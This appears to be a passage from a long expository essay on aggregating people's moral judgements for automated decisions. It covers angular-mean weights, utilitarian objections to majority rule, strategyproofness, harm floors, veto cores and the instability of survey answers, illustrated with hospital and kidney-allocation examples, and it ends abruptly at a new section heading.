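A fixed weight vector gives the same decision in identical cases, and a well-chosen one can still give a minority its proportional share of decisions. Baharav and colleagues propose using the angular mean, which is the vector with the smallest average squared angle to the voters' vectors. Each group influences it according to the group's size.

For two groups, the calculation is short. If the groups' vectors are φ degrees apart and the collective vector is ψ degrees from the majority's, the quantity to minimise is

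0.7 × ψ² + 0.3 × (φ − ψ)²

The minimum is at ψ = 0.3φ. The minority prevails in ψ/φ of contested cases, so its share is 30% at any angle short of direct opposition. When the groups are 90 degrees apart, the angular mean lies 27 degrees from the majority's vector, and the ordinary average lies 23.2 degrees from it. When the groups are 150 degrees apart, the angular mean lies 45 degrees away and the ordinary average 18.8.

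If the groups are directly opposed, vectors 54 degrees from the majority's on either side are equally good. The minority's share is 30% with either one, but which cases it wins depends on an arbitrary choice between them.

Baharav and colleagues prove a more general result for any number of groups and features. If the options vary equally in every direction, a group that makes up a share α of the population agrees, on average, with the collective ranking on at least that share of pairs of options. They prove this by showing that the angular mean is never more than (1 − α) × 180 degrees from the group's vector. For a group of 30%, the limit is 126 degrees, which corresponds to agreement on 30% of pairs.

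In the theorem, a group's share is calculated over all pairs, including those on which everyone agrees. For two groups, the angular mean also gives proportional shares of the contested pairs, but the theorem does not extend this stronger guarantee to three or more groups. The guarantee is also weak for individuals. If 137 voters all have different weights, each is guaranteed agreement on only 1/137 of the pairs, or 0.7%. Likewise, if the members of the 30% minority have slightly different vectors, each is guaranteed only a tiny share rather than the group's 30%.

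No fixed weight vector can guarantee every group its share within each batch of decisions, even on average over many batches. Sometimes the options in a batch differ in nearly the same direction, so two opposed groups rank them in opposite orders. A fixed vector may then agree entirely with one group and not at all with the other. Baharav and colleagues prove that this problem shrinks as batches grow, roughly in proportion to 1/√m for m options. In a single dilemma with two options, one side has to lose, so proportionality is possible only over many dilemmas.

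The table compares the angular mean with other rules on three datasets. The voters are country models for the Moral Machine and individual people for kidneys and food donations. Each rule's score is for the voter who agreed with the results least relative to their entitlement. A score of 1 means that this voter got exactly their entitlement, and a lower score means that the rule failed to provide it. Proportional Sequential Borda repeatedly picks the winner of a Borda count and then reduces the weight of the voters who contributed most to that win.

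| Data | Voters | Ordinary average | Angular mean | Borda count | Proportional Sequential Borda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Machine | 137 | 111 | 111 | 111 | 111 |
| Kidney allocation | 404 | 134 | 135 | 133 | 135 |
| Food donations | 19 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Moral Machine, two features | 137 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 4.5 | 30 |
| Kidney allocation, two features | 404 | 0.3 | 3.3 | 11 | 76 |
| Food donations, two features | 19 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 5.7 |

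All the rules did well on the original data, because the voters largely agreed. In the Moral Machine data, the vectors for each pair of countries were only 21 degrees apart on average, and never more than 54. The ordinary average was within about one degree of the angular mean in all three datasets. Even the country with the lowest agreement agreed with about 81% of the collective comparisons.

To create more disagreement, the researchers kept only the two features that made the angles between voters vary the most. The ordinary average then failed on two of the three datasets, while the angular mean always passed. But even with a pass, the voters who did worst agreed with few of the results. A score of 1.9 among 137 voters means agreement on about 1.4% of comparisons. Proportional Sequential Borda, which adjusts its decisions within each batch, raised this to about 22%.

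These tests used the weights fitted to people's answers and did not account for strategic reports. With the angular mean, as with the ordinary average, a majority can cancel a minority's influence by misreporting its preferences. When the groups are 90 degrees apart, the majority can report a vector about 39 degrees from its true one, on the side away from the minority. The angular mean then equals the majority's true vector, so the minority never prevails.

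The angular mean can also produce weights that none of the voters would defend. Suppose 70% of voters care only about long waits, so their weights on youth and waiting time are (0, 1). The other 30% think a long wait should count against a patient and care slightly about youth, with weights of about (0.17, −0.98). The groups are 170 degrees apart, and the angular mean is about (0.78, 0.63). It divides the contested cases 70 to 30 by giving youth more weight than waiting time, although the majority gives youth no weight and the minority gives it very little. A hospital that published these weights would have a proportional policy but could not explain to an older patient why youth matters so much.

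## What if the losing side cares more or is harmed more?

A minority that wins its proportional share of decisions can still lose the ones that matter most to it. Suppose a hospital asks its 100 dialysis patients whether to move their clinic across town. The move would shorten weekly travel by one hour for 60 patients and lengthen it by three hours for each of the other 40. If everyone votes for their own convenience, the move wins 60 to 40. The majority saves 60 hours a week in total, but the minority loses 120, so the patients as a group spend 60 more hours a week traveling.

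### The utilitarian objection

Utilitarians think the right choice is the one that produces the most total welfare, so they would reject the move. *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) explains that utilitarianism adds up utilities on a scale that is comparable between people. May's theorem doesn't answer the objection, because it assumes ballots that don't record how strong each voter's preference is.

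The majority's choice lowers total welfare whenever the ratio of the minority's average stake to the majority's is greater than the ratio of majority to minority votes. In a 60 to 40 vote, the minority's average stake must be more than 1.5 times the majority's. The threshold is about 1.04 times at 51 to 49 and nine times at 90 to 10. The result is therefore weak evidence of which option gives more total welfare when the vote is close, and considerably stronger evidence when it is lopsided.

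Some writers hope that turnout will reflect how much people care. *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* mentions a conjecture by Ely that when voting is voluntary, people who care more are more likely to vote, which pushes the result towards the utilitarian one. If all 40 patients who would lose three hours vote, but only half of the other 60 do, the move fails by 40 to 30. The paper calls this kind of hope optimistic. A virtual democracy removes this safeguard, since each person's model votes in every case, however little that person cares.

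The objection is weaker if people vote for what they think is right rather than what benefits them. A patient who would save an hour but thinks about everyone's travel has a reason to vote against the move. If all 100 patients were utilitarians who knew the facts, they would all vote against it. When people vote this way, the majority goes wrong by utilitarian standards only if it misjudges the harm or gives it too little weight.

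A minority can also care more about a moral question without having more to lose. Someone may be appalled that a car with failed brakes would swerve, even though they will never be near one. Utilitarians have a clear reason to count the hours that patients lose, but much less reason to count how strongly a bystander holds a conviction, since people can hold mistaken convictions as strongly as correct ones. If Adler is right that moral preferences only rank options, they may have no strength to count.

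### Comparing one person's loss with another's

Hours are easy to add up because they are the same length for everyone, but an hour may matter more to a patient with two jobs than to one who has retired. To calculate total welfare, the hospital needs a scale that applies to all its patients, and their choices do not provide one. If we multiply every number on one patient's scale by ten, the scale still represents the same preferences, even between gambles, so the patient's choices cannot show which scale is right. But the choice of scale changes the total. If each of the 40 patients loses 1.5 units of welfare instead of 3, the gains and losses cancel out.

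Random utility models don't solve this problem. They scale each person's utilities by how consistently that person answers, and a patient can be perfectly consistent about something trivial. The best-known argument for adding up utilities, economist John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem, doesn't solve it either. Wojtowicz and colleagues rely on this theorem to justify weighted sums of people's utilities. It shows that a group's preferences must take that form if they meet certain conditions of rationality and respect people's unanimous indifference, but it doesn't determine how much weight each person should get.

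One reply is to put everyone on the same scale by convention, counting each person's preferred option as 1 and the other as 0. An option's total is then its number of votes, so majority rule maximises welfare. But using this convention means assuming that everyone has the same amount at stake, which is the point in dispute.

A less restrictive convention gives each person's preferred option a value of 1 and lets the other have any value from 0 to 1. After a vote of 60 to 40, the majority's option can then produce only 60% as much welfare as the alternative, if the 60 are almost indifferent and the 40 find the winning option worthless. *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (2022) shows that, under this kind of scaling, the rule with the best worst case is random dictatorship, which picks each option with a probability equal to its share of the vote. Here it guarantees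 an average of 76% of the highest possible welfare, because 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.76. But if everyone cares equally and values their less preferred option at 0, the lottery produces an average welfare of 0.52 per person, compared with 0.6 under majority rule.

Rough comparisons are often good enough. Almost everyone would agree that missing a transplant is worse than missing a parking space, whoever the two people are. In the clinic example, the move lowers total welfare unless, on average, an hour lost by one of the 40 matters less than half as much as an hour gained by one of the 60. The hospital can judge whether that is plausible without an exact scale.

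### Why not ask people how much they care?

The hospital could let patients score the move from −10 to +10 and add up the scores. If everyone gives one point per hour, the 60 supporters contribute +60 and the 40 opponents −120, so the move fails. But the supporters have a reason to exaggerate. If they all report +10, their total is +600, and the move passes even if every opponent reports −10, for a total of −400. Once everyone exaggerates as much as possible, the scores contain the same information as a show of hands.

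*A General Impossibility Theorem on Pareto Efficiency and Bayesian Incentive Compatibility* (2023) attributes a broad conflict between efficient decisions and honest reports to this incentive to exaggerate. According to Dasgupta and Maskin, in *Strategy-Proofness, IIA, and Majority Rule*, Kenneth Arrow noted that we can find out which of two options a person prefers by offering the choice, but he thought there was no reliable way to find out how strongly they prefer it. Dasgupta and Maskin support this view by proving that voting rules based on strength of preference cannot be strategyproof.

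In a single choice between two options, a strategyproof rule cannot treat strong and weak supporters of an option differently. If everyone else's ballots are fixed, either one patient's ballot makes no difference, or some ballots lead to the move and others to staying. In the second case, anyone who prefers the move does best with a ballot that leads to it, whether they would gain an hour or a minute. A strategyproof rule must therefore give all of them the move when they vote honestly. A lottery does not help, because every supporter would want the ballot with the highest chance of a move.

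This gives majority rule a defence that May's theorem alone does not provide. *Sequential unanimity voting rules for binary social choice* (2024) points out that if nobody is indifferent, May's condition of positive responsiveness reduces to strategyproofness, meaning that no voter can gain by misreporting their preference. With an odd number of voters, majority rule is then the only strategyproof rule that treats all voters alike and both options alike. Dasgupta and Maskin prove a similar result for more than two options, in cases where people's preferences allow at least one voting rule to meet the conditions of their proof.

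Equal votes also protect honest voters from those who exaggerate. On a score ballot, a patient who truthfully reports −3 has less influence than a neighbour who would lose only an hour but reports −10. With one vote each, they have the same influence.

But equal votes prevent exaggeration by ignoring all reports of how much people care or would be harmed, including the true ones. This sacrifices useful information for little benefit when exaggeration is unlikely, as in a research survey whose results will not affect the people who answer it. It is also unnecessary when there is other evidence of what people stand to lose. The hospital can work out travel times from its patients' addresses without asking how they feel about the journey.

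### Is the minority usually more certain?

The objection would matter less in practice if minorities rarely cared more than majorities. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (Chen, Shin and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on a related question. The researchers studied 135 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were at fault. One poster, for example, had not told their partner that they were a millionaire. Other users had left 54,827 verdicts with comments, and the researchers used a language model to classify each commenter as certain or not.

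When the minority made up less than about 30% of the verdicts, the majority was usually the more certain side. When the split was closer to even, either side could be more certain. Only 30 of the dilemmas had minorities below 30%, so the first pattern is based on fairly few cases.

Being certain of a moral view is different from caring strongly about it. A person can be certain that a friend was slightly rude, or torn over whether to turn off a parent's life support. The commenters were also strangers to the conflicts they judged, so their certainty doesn't show who stood to lose more. If more certain people do tend to care more, the utilitarian objection applies mainly to close votes, because a small minority is usually less sure of its view and each member would have to care several times as much to outweigh a large majority.

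Chen and colleagues also found that certainty depends on what people know about others' views. In an experiment, 2,159 participants each judged two of the dilemmas, saw information about the Reddit verdicts, and then judged the dilemmas again. A control group did an unrelated task instead of seeing that information. The researchers counted a judgement as weakened if the person switched sides or became less confident.

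| Information shown | Judgements that weakened |
|---|---|
| None | 5.3% |
| How certain each side was | 10.6% |
| How many people took each side | 15.9% |
| Both | 12.1% |

Among people who saw only the numbers on each side, 27.3% of minority judgements weakened, compared with 7.9% of majority judgements. A system that weighted votes by confidence would therefore give a minority less influence if it asked people how confident they were after publishing the count. Chen and colleagues caution that the changes do not show whether people's judgements improved, since participants received no new arguments or facts.

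### Do people want a larger majority when someone will be harmed?

In *Experimental Assessment of Aggregation Principles in Argumentation-enabled Collective Intelligence* (Awad, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2017), 400 people in the United States each read six stories about a ten-member committee. In one, the committee had to decide whether the government should follow an expert's recommendation to stock up on flu medicine. The members disagreed about whether the expert had a financial interest in the medicine. Participants saw how the members had voted on the arguments and chose whether the committee should follow the larger side or declare itself undecided and pass the matter on.

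Three of each participant's six stories involved a decision that would harm an individual, such as banning a football player for three games. Participants followed the majority in 59% of these cases and 68% of the others, or 64% overall. They were less willing to follow it when the committee had split six to four than nine to one. When the vote was close and the decision harmful, they hesitated between the two answers.

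People thus seem to become more cautious about majority decisions when someone will suffer, but not to reject them. Participants did not significantly prefer to leave the committee undecided in any of the 16 combinations of conditions. Telling them that every member would share responsibility for a mistake made no detectable difference. Awad and colleagues suggest that having every member defend an indecision nobody voted for may be worse than having a few defend a decision they opposed.

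The experiment compared following the majority with postponing the decision, not with adopting the minority's answer, so it is weaker evidence about decisions that can't be postponed. Someone who wants a committee to investigate further before it bans a player may still want a car with failed brakes to do what most people prefer.

### Thresholds and the price of votes

A supermajority threshold builds this caution into the rule. Suppose the hospital expects that each person who loses from a change will usually lose about three times as much as each winner gains. A change raises total welfare only if at least 75% of patients benefit, so the hospital could require 75% of the vote, and the clinic's move, with 60% support, would fail. More generally, if each loser loses r times as much as each winner gains, the right threshold is r/(1 + r).

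This rule uses strength of preference without anyone having to report it, so it remains strategyproof. But it uses only an average that the hospital estimated in advance. If the move instead saved three hours for each of 40 patients and took one hour from each of 60 others, it would save 60 hours overall, yet the threshold would block it by an even wider margin than majority rule would. A threshold helps only when the people who prefer the status quo tend to have more at stake.

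Economists have studied how well voting works when the threshold for passing a proposal is well chosen. In *Garbled Elections*, Schmitz and Tröger (2006) say that majority votes on public goods typically produce inefficient decisions, and analyse how inefficient they can be even with the best threshold. Rachidi (2021) considers more than two options, with preferences that generalise Duncan Black's single-peaked ones. In that setting, among rules that treat all voters alike and give them no reason to misrepresent their preferences, the one with the highest expected welfare is a series of yes-or-no votes whose thresholds depend on the options at stake.

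Quadratic voting, which the economist Glen Weyl developed, lets people express how strongly they feel but discourages exaggeration by making each extra vote cost more than the last. Each person buys votes with credits, and n votes cost n² credits, so people who care three times as much have a reason to buy about three times as many votes. If the 60 supporters each buy one vote for one credit and the 40 opponents each buy three votes for nine credits, the move fails by 120 votes to 60.

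The credits must be worth something outside this vote, or everyone will spend them all on it. If they are money, rich patients can afford more votes. If they are a fixed allowance for many decisions, people can save them for what matters most, but they need some idea of which decisions are coming. Groups can also cheat. Nine friends who buy one vote each spend nine credits in total, while one person would spend 81 on nine votes.

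### A minimum for everyone

Thresholds protect whoever prefers the status quo. A harm floor, which Wojtowicz and colleagues propose, instead protects any person whom a system's decisions would leave too badly off overall. As before, let d be the amount by which a person scores the first option above the second in a dilemma, and let p be the probability that the system chooses the first option. The person's welfare U is then

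U = the average of d × (p − ½) over all the dilemmas the system meets

If U is negative, the person would be better off with coin tosses, and Wojtowicz and colleagues count that as harm. With N people, weights w₁ to w_N and floors b₁ to b_N, the task is to

maximise w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + w_N U_N, subject to Uₙ ≥ bₙ for every person n

For example, suppose the hospital has to decide two things, and that every patient's weight is 1.

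| | Move the clinic | Change its hours | U if both pass | U if only the move passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of 60 patients | +3 | +1 | +1 | +0.5 |
| Each of 40 patients | −1 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Total | +140 | +20 | +40 | +30 |

Both changes increase total welfare, so without a floor the hospital would adopt both. The 40 patients would lose twice, and their U would be −0.5. With a floor of zero for everyone, the best plan is to move the clinic and keep its hours. The 40 patients get their way on the hours because the others lose least there, and the total falls from 40 to 30.

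Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that such a plan always maximises an ordinary weighted sum, but with different weights. Each person's weight rises from wₙ to wₙ + ηₙ, where ηₙ (eta) is zero for everyone whose welfare is above their floor. The hospital in the example gets the same plan if it doubles the weight of each of the 40 patients. The move then scores 60 × 3 − 40 × 2 = +100, while the change of hours scores 60 × 1 − 40 × 2 = −20. The floor's effect can therefore be shown fairly readably as a list of who received extra weight and how much.

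The designer still has to choose the floors. A floor of zero guarantees that everyone does at least as well as with coin tosses. Other floors guarantee that nobody does worse than under random dictatorship, or that nobody loses more than, say, 5% of the most they could gain. The strictest option is to give everyone the same floor and raise it as high as possible, which maximises the welfare of the worst-off person.

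A zero floor has an advantage over the utilitarian total because it does not require comparisons between people. If we multiply all of one patient's scores by ten, their U becomes ten times as large but keeps its sign. The system needs comparisons only when it chooses among the plans that satisfy every floor.

A zero floor doesn't help with a single contested dilemma, though. If one person prefers staying on course and another prefers swerving, any probability other than one half puts one of them below zero, so the system has to toss a coin. Floors only work over a series of decisions, where gains on some can make up for losses on others.

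They also reward exaggeration. Suppose the 40 patients pretend that the move would cost them two hours instead of one. To hold their reported welfare at zero, the hospital must now keep the old hours and move the clinic with only 75% probability. Their true U rises from 0 to 0.125.

### What the floors cost

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested harm floors on the judgements of 2,387 people who compared answers from language models. They fitted a weight vector to each person's choices and calculated everyone's welfare under several rules. Without floors, some people did worse than they would have with coin tosses, whether the system maximised total welfare, followed random dictatorship or learned from everyone's pooled choices. With floors, nobody fell below the chosen level, but raising the floor lowered average welfare.

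A small number of people accounted for most of that loss. If the researchers removed one of the people whose floor was binding, everyone else benefited. This reverses the problem with majority rule, because one person with very unusual preferences can now make thousands of others worse off. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe two ways to limit this. One caps how much the system may reduce other people's total welfare to accommodate any one person. The other requires people to accept a personal loss if it brings a large enough gain to society, with a number between 0 and 1 setting how much sacrifice the system may impose.

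How often floors are needed depends on how people disagree. The researchers compared four datasets. In the Moral Machine and language-model data, people often disagreed about direction, so a feature that counted for an option with one person counted against it with another. In the kidney and food donation data, people mostly agreed about direction but disagreed about how much each feature mattered. The table also shows the majority's average lead over the minority and the share of the highest possible total welfare that random dictatorship loses.

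| Data | Main kind of disagreement | Majority's average lead | Welfare lost by random dictatorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | Magnitude | 66 points | 15.7% |
| Language-model answers | Direction | 60 points | 26.0% |
| Food donations | Magnitude | 52 points | 31.0% |
| Moral Machine | Direction | 41 points | 41.8% |

The loss is smaller where the average majority is larger, because a voter drawn at random is then more likely to agree with most others. But votes can still be close when people agree on which way each factor should count and disagree only on how much. Two people may both want food to go to poor neighbourhoods and to places nearby, but vote differently when the poorest neighbourhood is far away. This may be why majorities are smaller in the food donation data than in the language-model data, even though there is more agreement about which way each factor should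 count.

All these figures measure welfare by the size of a fitted weight, although that size partly reflects how consistently a person answers. "Harm" here means only that the system often decides against a person's judgement. A Moral Machine visitor with negative welfare has lost many votes but has not been physically hurt by the outcomes.

### Caring about the most dissatisfied voter

Harm floors rely on numerical scores, but the egalitarian rules that Botan and colleagues study need only yes-or-no answers to a set of linked questions. One of them, MaxHam, is the rule from the heavy drinkers example. It minimises the number of disagreements with the outcome for the person who disagrees most. Another, MaxEq, minimises the gap between the most and least satisfied people.

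The two can give very different results. Suppose two members of a hospital committee answer six questions. The first says yes only to questions 1 and 2, and the second only to questions 3 and 4. The questions are linked, so only four sets of answers are possible.

| Group's answers | First member's disagreements | Second member's disagreements | Largest | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first member's | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
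| The second member's | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Yes to question 2 only | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Yes to everything | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

MaxHam selects "yes to question 2 only", because then nobody disagrees with more than three answers. MaxEq selects "yes to everything", which makes the members equally dissatisfied, although both would be better off with MaxHam's choice. Botan and colleagues suggest that equality might matter more in some settings, such as a kindergarten where a teacher chooses toys and wants to avoid envy.

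Neither rule considers how many people hold each view. If another 98 people joined the committee and all agreed with the first member, the results would be the same. This protects the second member completely from being outnumbered, but it also lets one eccentric person pull a hundred others towards a compromise. On a single dilemma with two options, both rules return a tie unless everyone agrees, because under either option someone disagrees completely and someone else doesn't disagree at all. Like harm floors, these rules can only compromise across several decisions.

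MaxHam and MaxEq are also open to manipulation. Suppose the only allowed outcomes are yes to none of the six questions, yes to the first two, yes to the first three, or yes to all six. One member wants yes to the first three, and the other wants yes to none. Both rules choose yes to the first two. But if the first member pretends to want yes to all six, both rules choose yes to the first three, which is what that member wanted. Botan and colleagues prove that no rule with MaxHam's aim is strategyproof, and their proof also covers rules with MaxEq's aim.

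MaxHam offers some protection against strategic voting, because nobody can gain by abstaining or by reporting the exact opposite of their true answers. People can gain in both ways under MaxEq, so it is riskier where strategic voting is likely.

### Letting a minority block the worst options

A minority that cannot choose the result might still be able to rule out what it finds intolerable. The disapproval veto core, which Dong and colleagues define, gives groups this power in proportion to their size. Everyone reports how they rank the options and which ones they find acceptable. A group can block an option if it meets two conditions:

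- Everyone in the group finds the option unacceptable.
- The share of all options that everyone in the group prefers to it is greater than 1 − s/n, where s is the size of the group and n is the number of voters.

Suppose the hospital has ten possible sites for its clinic, and the same 40 of its 100 patients rank them identically. These 40 can block a site if they prefer more than 60% of the sites to it. They prefer at least seven sites to each of their bottom three, so they can rule out those three if they all find them unacceptable. The other 60 patients cannot prevent this.

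With two equally weighted options, the protection disappears. If everyone in a group prefers staying to moving, they prefer half of the options to moving. The second condition then requires that ½ > 1 − s/n, so s/n must be greater than one half and only a majority can block an option. If everyone finds only their preferred option acceptable, the majority rules out the option it opposes and keeps the one it favours, exactly as under majority rule. A tie leaves both options in place. The only difference from majority rule is that people who find their second choice acceptable don't help to block it. If 60 patients prefer the move but only 45 of them find staying unacceptable, both options remain.

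A minority's power therefore depends on who draws up the list. The 40 patients can block three sites on a list of ten, but none when the list has only one distant site and the present one. If the hospital puts seven distant sites on the list of ten, the patients can block only three of those seven.

Dong and colleagues tested how often ordinary majority approval overrides such vetoes. They simulated 60 votes on types of kidney patient, using the weights of 301 survey participants. In 37 of the 60 votes, a rule that accepted every type with at least 50% approval let through at least one type that a group should have been able to block. This never happened in 60 similar votes with Moral Machine data.

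The veto core has the opposite weakness. In all 120 votes, it accepted options that fewer than half of the voters approved, because the people who disapproved did not agree closely enough to block them together. Dong and colleagues therefore recommend a stronger version, the approval-weighted veto core, which replaces n in the second condition with the number of people who approve the option. This guarantees that at least half of the voters approve each accepted option, while giving small groups only slightly more power than before.

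With two options, this version no longer reduces to majority rule. Suppose 60 patients accept only the move and 40 accept only staying. The 40 can block the move, because ½ > 1 − 40/60, and the 60 can block staying. Any minority of more than a third can block the majority's choice, which leaves the group with no acceptable option. A hospital could look for a third site, but a car with failed brakes may have only two options.

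## Are people's forced choices fit to be counted?

Majority rule, harm floors and veto rules all start from people's answers, so errors in the answers carry over into the result. Majority rule is most vulnerable to these errors when the vote is close, because a few wrong answers can then reverse the result.

Suppose 52% of a large population favour option A, but each answer in a survey has a 0.1 probability of being wrong, because people misread the question, click on the wrong picture or choose on a whim. A's expected share of the answers is 0.52 × 0.9 + 0.48 × 0.1 = 51.6%. The errors shrink A's expected lead from 4 points to 3.2. The table shows the chance that B still wins in a random sample.

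| People asked | No errors | One answer in ten wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 46% | 47% |
| 101 | 34% | 37% |
| 1,001 | 10% | 16% |
| 10,001 | 0.003% | 0.07% |

An error rate of e multiplies the majority's lead by 1 − 2e, so a survey needs about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many people to keep the same risk of picking the wrong winner. If one answer in ten is wrong, it needs about 56% more people.

A larger sample cannot correct errors that mostly favor one option. If those errors are common enough to reverse the result, asking more people only makes the wrong result more certain.

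### The same dilemma on another day

An error rate of one in ten is realistic for hard moral questions. For *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues asked people to choose between kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session contained 60 comparisons, six of which were repeated in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the features and swapped the patients between left and right to make the repeats harder to recognise. Their main study recruited 82 people, and the results come from the 52 who gave at least 300 answers.

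People gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time on the three easy repeated dilemmas, but departed from it 12% to 14% of the time on the three hard ones. Only five of the 52 people never changed their answer to any of the six dilemmas.

People wavered most when a model of their other choices gave the two patients similar scores. Slips of the finger don't explain the wavering, because a window asked people to confirm each choice and they went back less than 2% of the time. Haste doesn't explain it either, since people took longer over their unusual answers than over their usual ones. The dilemmas on which individuals wavered also divided the group, so errors were most common where they could most easily change the result of a majority vote.

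In one hard dilemma, 52.9% of all answers favoured the first patient. Boerstler and colleagues say it is difficult to be certain that this patient is the group's choice, because people's answers were unstable. The small sample is a bigger reason for doubt. A different 52 people could easily have moved the result by five points, whereas much of each person's wavering averages out because people answered this dilemma up to 20 times each.

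When people answer the same question repeatedly, we also have to decide what to count. Suppose five people answer ten times each. Three of them choose A six times and B four times, and the other two always choose B. If we count each person's usual answer, A wins by three to two. If we count all 50 answers, B wins by 32 to 18. If we ask everyone only once, as in an ordinary survey, A wins only if all three people whose answers vary choose it, which has a probability of 0.6³, or about 22%.

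### Noise or a change of mind?

Counting the usual answer makes sense if the other answers are noise, but some may reflect a change of mind. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a larger version of the experiment, with patients who differed in up to eight features. Of 1,227 people who passed the attention checks, 404 completed at least three of the five sessions. These 404 changed their answers 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the dilemma. Those who dropped out may have been less consistent, so the rates for the public could be higher.

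The researchers also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session. Some people relied more and more on the feature that mattered most to them. They may have been getting tired, which would make their early answers more trustworthy, or they may have worked out what they thought, which would favor the later ones. Another 153 people gave unsteady answers, and the weights their fitted models assigned to different features kept shifting. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone cannot show why a particular person changed, and that researchers need to ask people for their reasons.

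*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* reports interviews with 20 members of the American public. Each participant imagined serving on a hospital committee writing rules for kidney allocation and talked through three comparisons. Two of these, taken from Boerstler and colleagues' hard dilemmas, were the same for everyone. Participants split 14 to 6 on one and 12 to 8 on the other.

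Four of the 20 people interviewed reversed an opinion during the conversation. When the interviewer asked for their reasons, two changed their minds about whether dependents should count. Another had said that a patient's ability to work should not count, then used it as a sign of quality of life. Six were unsure of their judgements, and some said that more information about the patients could change their answer. The vote was 12 to 8, so it would have reversed if three people in the majority had changed their minds.

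Participants also reached their answers in different ways. Some ignored small differences, some gave each patient points, and some decided on one feature alone. In the closer vote, one participant chose by years of life gained and another by time on the waiting list, and they chose different patients. A direct vote avoids the inaccuracy of models that leave out these ways of deciding, but it gives a firm conviction the same weight as an opinion the voter would abandon after a minute's discussion.

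### Priorities that no single dilemma can express

A pairwise judgement cannot record some people's settled views. Flanigan and Si assume that a person has several priorities, each of which ranks decision rules, meaning plans for what to do in every case. A priority is separable if the best choice under it in one case does not depend on what happens in the others. Saving the most lives is separable, but sharing benefits equally is not, because who should benefit in one case depends on who benefits in the others.

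Suppose a food charity will make one delivery today and one tomorrow, each to either a shelter or a pantry. A voter mostly wants each place to get one delivery, and very slightly prefers the shelter. The voter scores each plan as 0.05 times the shelter's share of the deliveries, plus 0.95 if each place gets one.

| Today | Tomorrow | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Shelter | Shelter | 0.05 |
| Shelter | Pantry | 0.975 |
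| Pantry | Shelter | 0.975 |
| Pantry | Pantry | 0 |

Now suppose a survey asks only where today's delivery should go. Equality favours the shelter if the pantry will get tomorrow's delivery, and the pantry if the shelter will. These considerations balance exactly, so the slight preference for the shelter decides the answer. The same happens when the survey asks about tomorrow's delivery. If every voter thinks this way, the shelter wins both votes unanimously, and everyone gets a plan they consider almost the worst possible.

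Flanigan and Si prove that if a priority balances out like this in every dilemma, pairwise judgements cannot show how much weight it has. The answers would fit a weight of zero as well as a weight of almost one. When a priority does not balance exactly, the answers can be misleading. Suppose a voter wants the shelter to get 55% of deliveries and the pantry 45%. Sending everything to the pantry would be slightly worse than sending it all to the shelter, so the voter favours the shelter in each separate question. A system that follows these answers sends every delivery to the shelter.

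A preference for equal treatment raises a similar problem. A voter may not care which of two patients comes first, as long as swapping their sexes would not change the decision. No single answer can violate that view, because it concerns how two answers compare.

The proof assumes that voters give even weight to everything the rule might do in other cases. But a voter who knows that the shelter got yesterday's delivery can choose the pantry today. Chandak and colleagues note that people who vote on cases one at a time can adjust their answers in this way, but models fitted to isolated comparisons cannot. A charity could also ask people to vote on whole plans. A choice between "one delivery each" and "both to the shelter" is itself a dilemma with two options, and here the majority would get what it wants. This is difficult when there are many plans, and 20 deliveries to two places allow more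 than a million.

### When a person has no answer

A person may also be torn between priorities that do apply to the case at hand. Let a be the total weight of someone's reasons for option A, and b the total for option B. A random utility model predicts the answer from a − b alone. Flanigan and Si also look at a + b. With the thresholds they use in their first simulations, a person is

- indifferent if a + b < 0.25
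- torn if a + b ≥ 0.25 and |a − b| < 0.25 × (a + b)

Someone whose reasons for two options have strengths of 0.45 and 0.40 is torn, while someone whose reasons have strengths of 0.08 and 0.03 is indifferent. The difference is 0.05 in both cases, so a random utility model treats them alike. Flanigan and Si compare a choice between one's mother and a thousand strangers with a choice between an old sandwich and a plastic bag.

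The researchers also reread the 20 kidney interviews for signs of indecision, such as hedging, going back and forth, or saying that the choice was hard. Eighteen interviews had at least one sign, and eight had signs in two or more of the three comparisons. One participant said after choosing, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." These figures probably overstate how often people have no answer, because people hedge when they think aloud and the researchers had picked difficult dilemmas.

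In the simulations, a program learned the weights of 40 artificial people who had to choose even when they were torn or indifferent. The table shows how much these people lost from the resulting decisions, by their own standards, as a share of what was at stake.

| How people chose when undecided | Average loss | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|
| Tossed a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Followed their most important priority | 1.1% | 17% |
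| Favoured the recipient most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The average losses are small, but a rare bad decision could still be very bad for a patient. The last habit is the most worrying for a majority count. Undecided voters who toss a coin favour neither side, but if they favour people like themselves and most voters are young, young patients will gain votes that nobody gave them for a moral reason.

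Letting people say they were undecided made learning much faster. With both thresholds at 0.4, the error in the learned weights (at most 2) fell to 0.014 after 100 questions. It was 0.16 when people had to choose, even though the program had an exact model of how they chose, and 0.34 when the program discarded undecided answers. An undecided answer is useful because it shows that the reasons on the two sides nearly balance, or that neither side has much weight. The program learned almost as fast when people did not say which of the two they meant.

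Real people may gain less from the option to report indecision. The artificial participants reported theirs accurately, while a tired person might use the option to avoid thinking. The program also picked the most informative questions, which an ordinary survey does not.

Someone who is torn over one case may still have a view about how to decide a series of them. Chandak and colleagues mention the philosopher Nick Bostrom's proposal that people who are unsure which moral theory is right imagine a parliament in which each theory has seats in proportion to how much they believe it. If someone finds a theory 30% credible, a proportional voting rule could then give it about 30% of the decisions.

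### Counting the undecided

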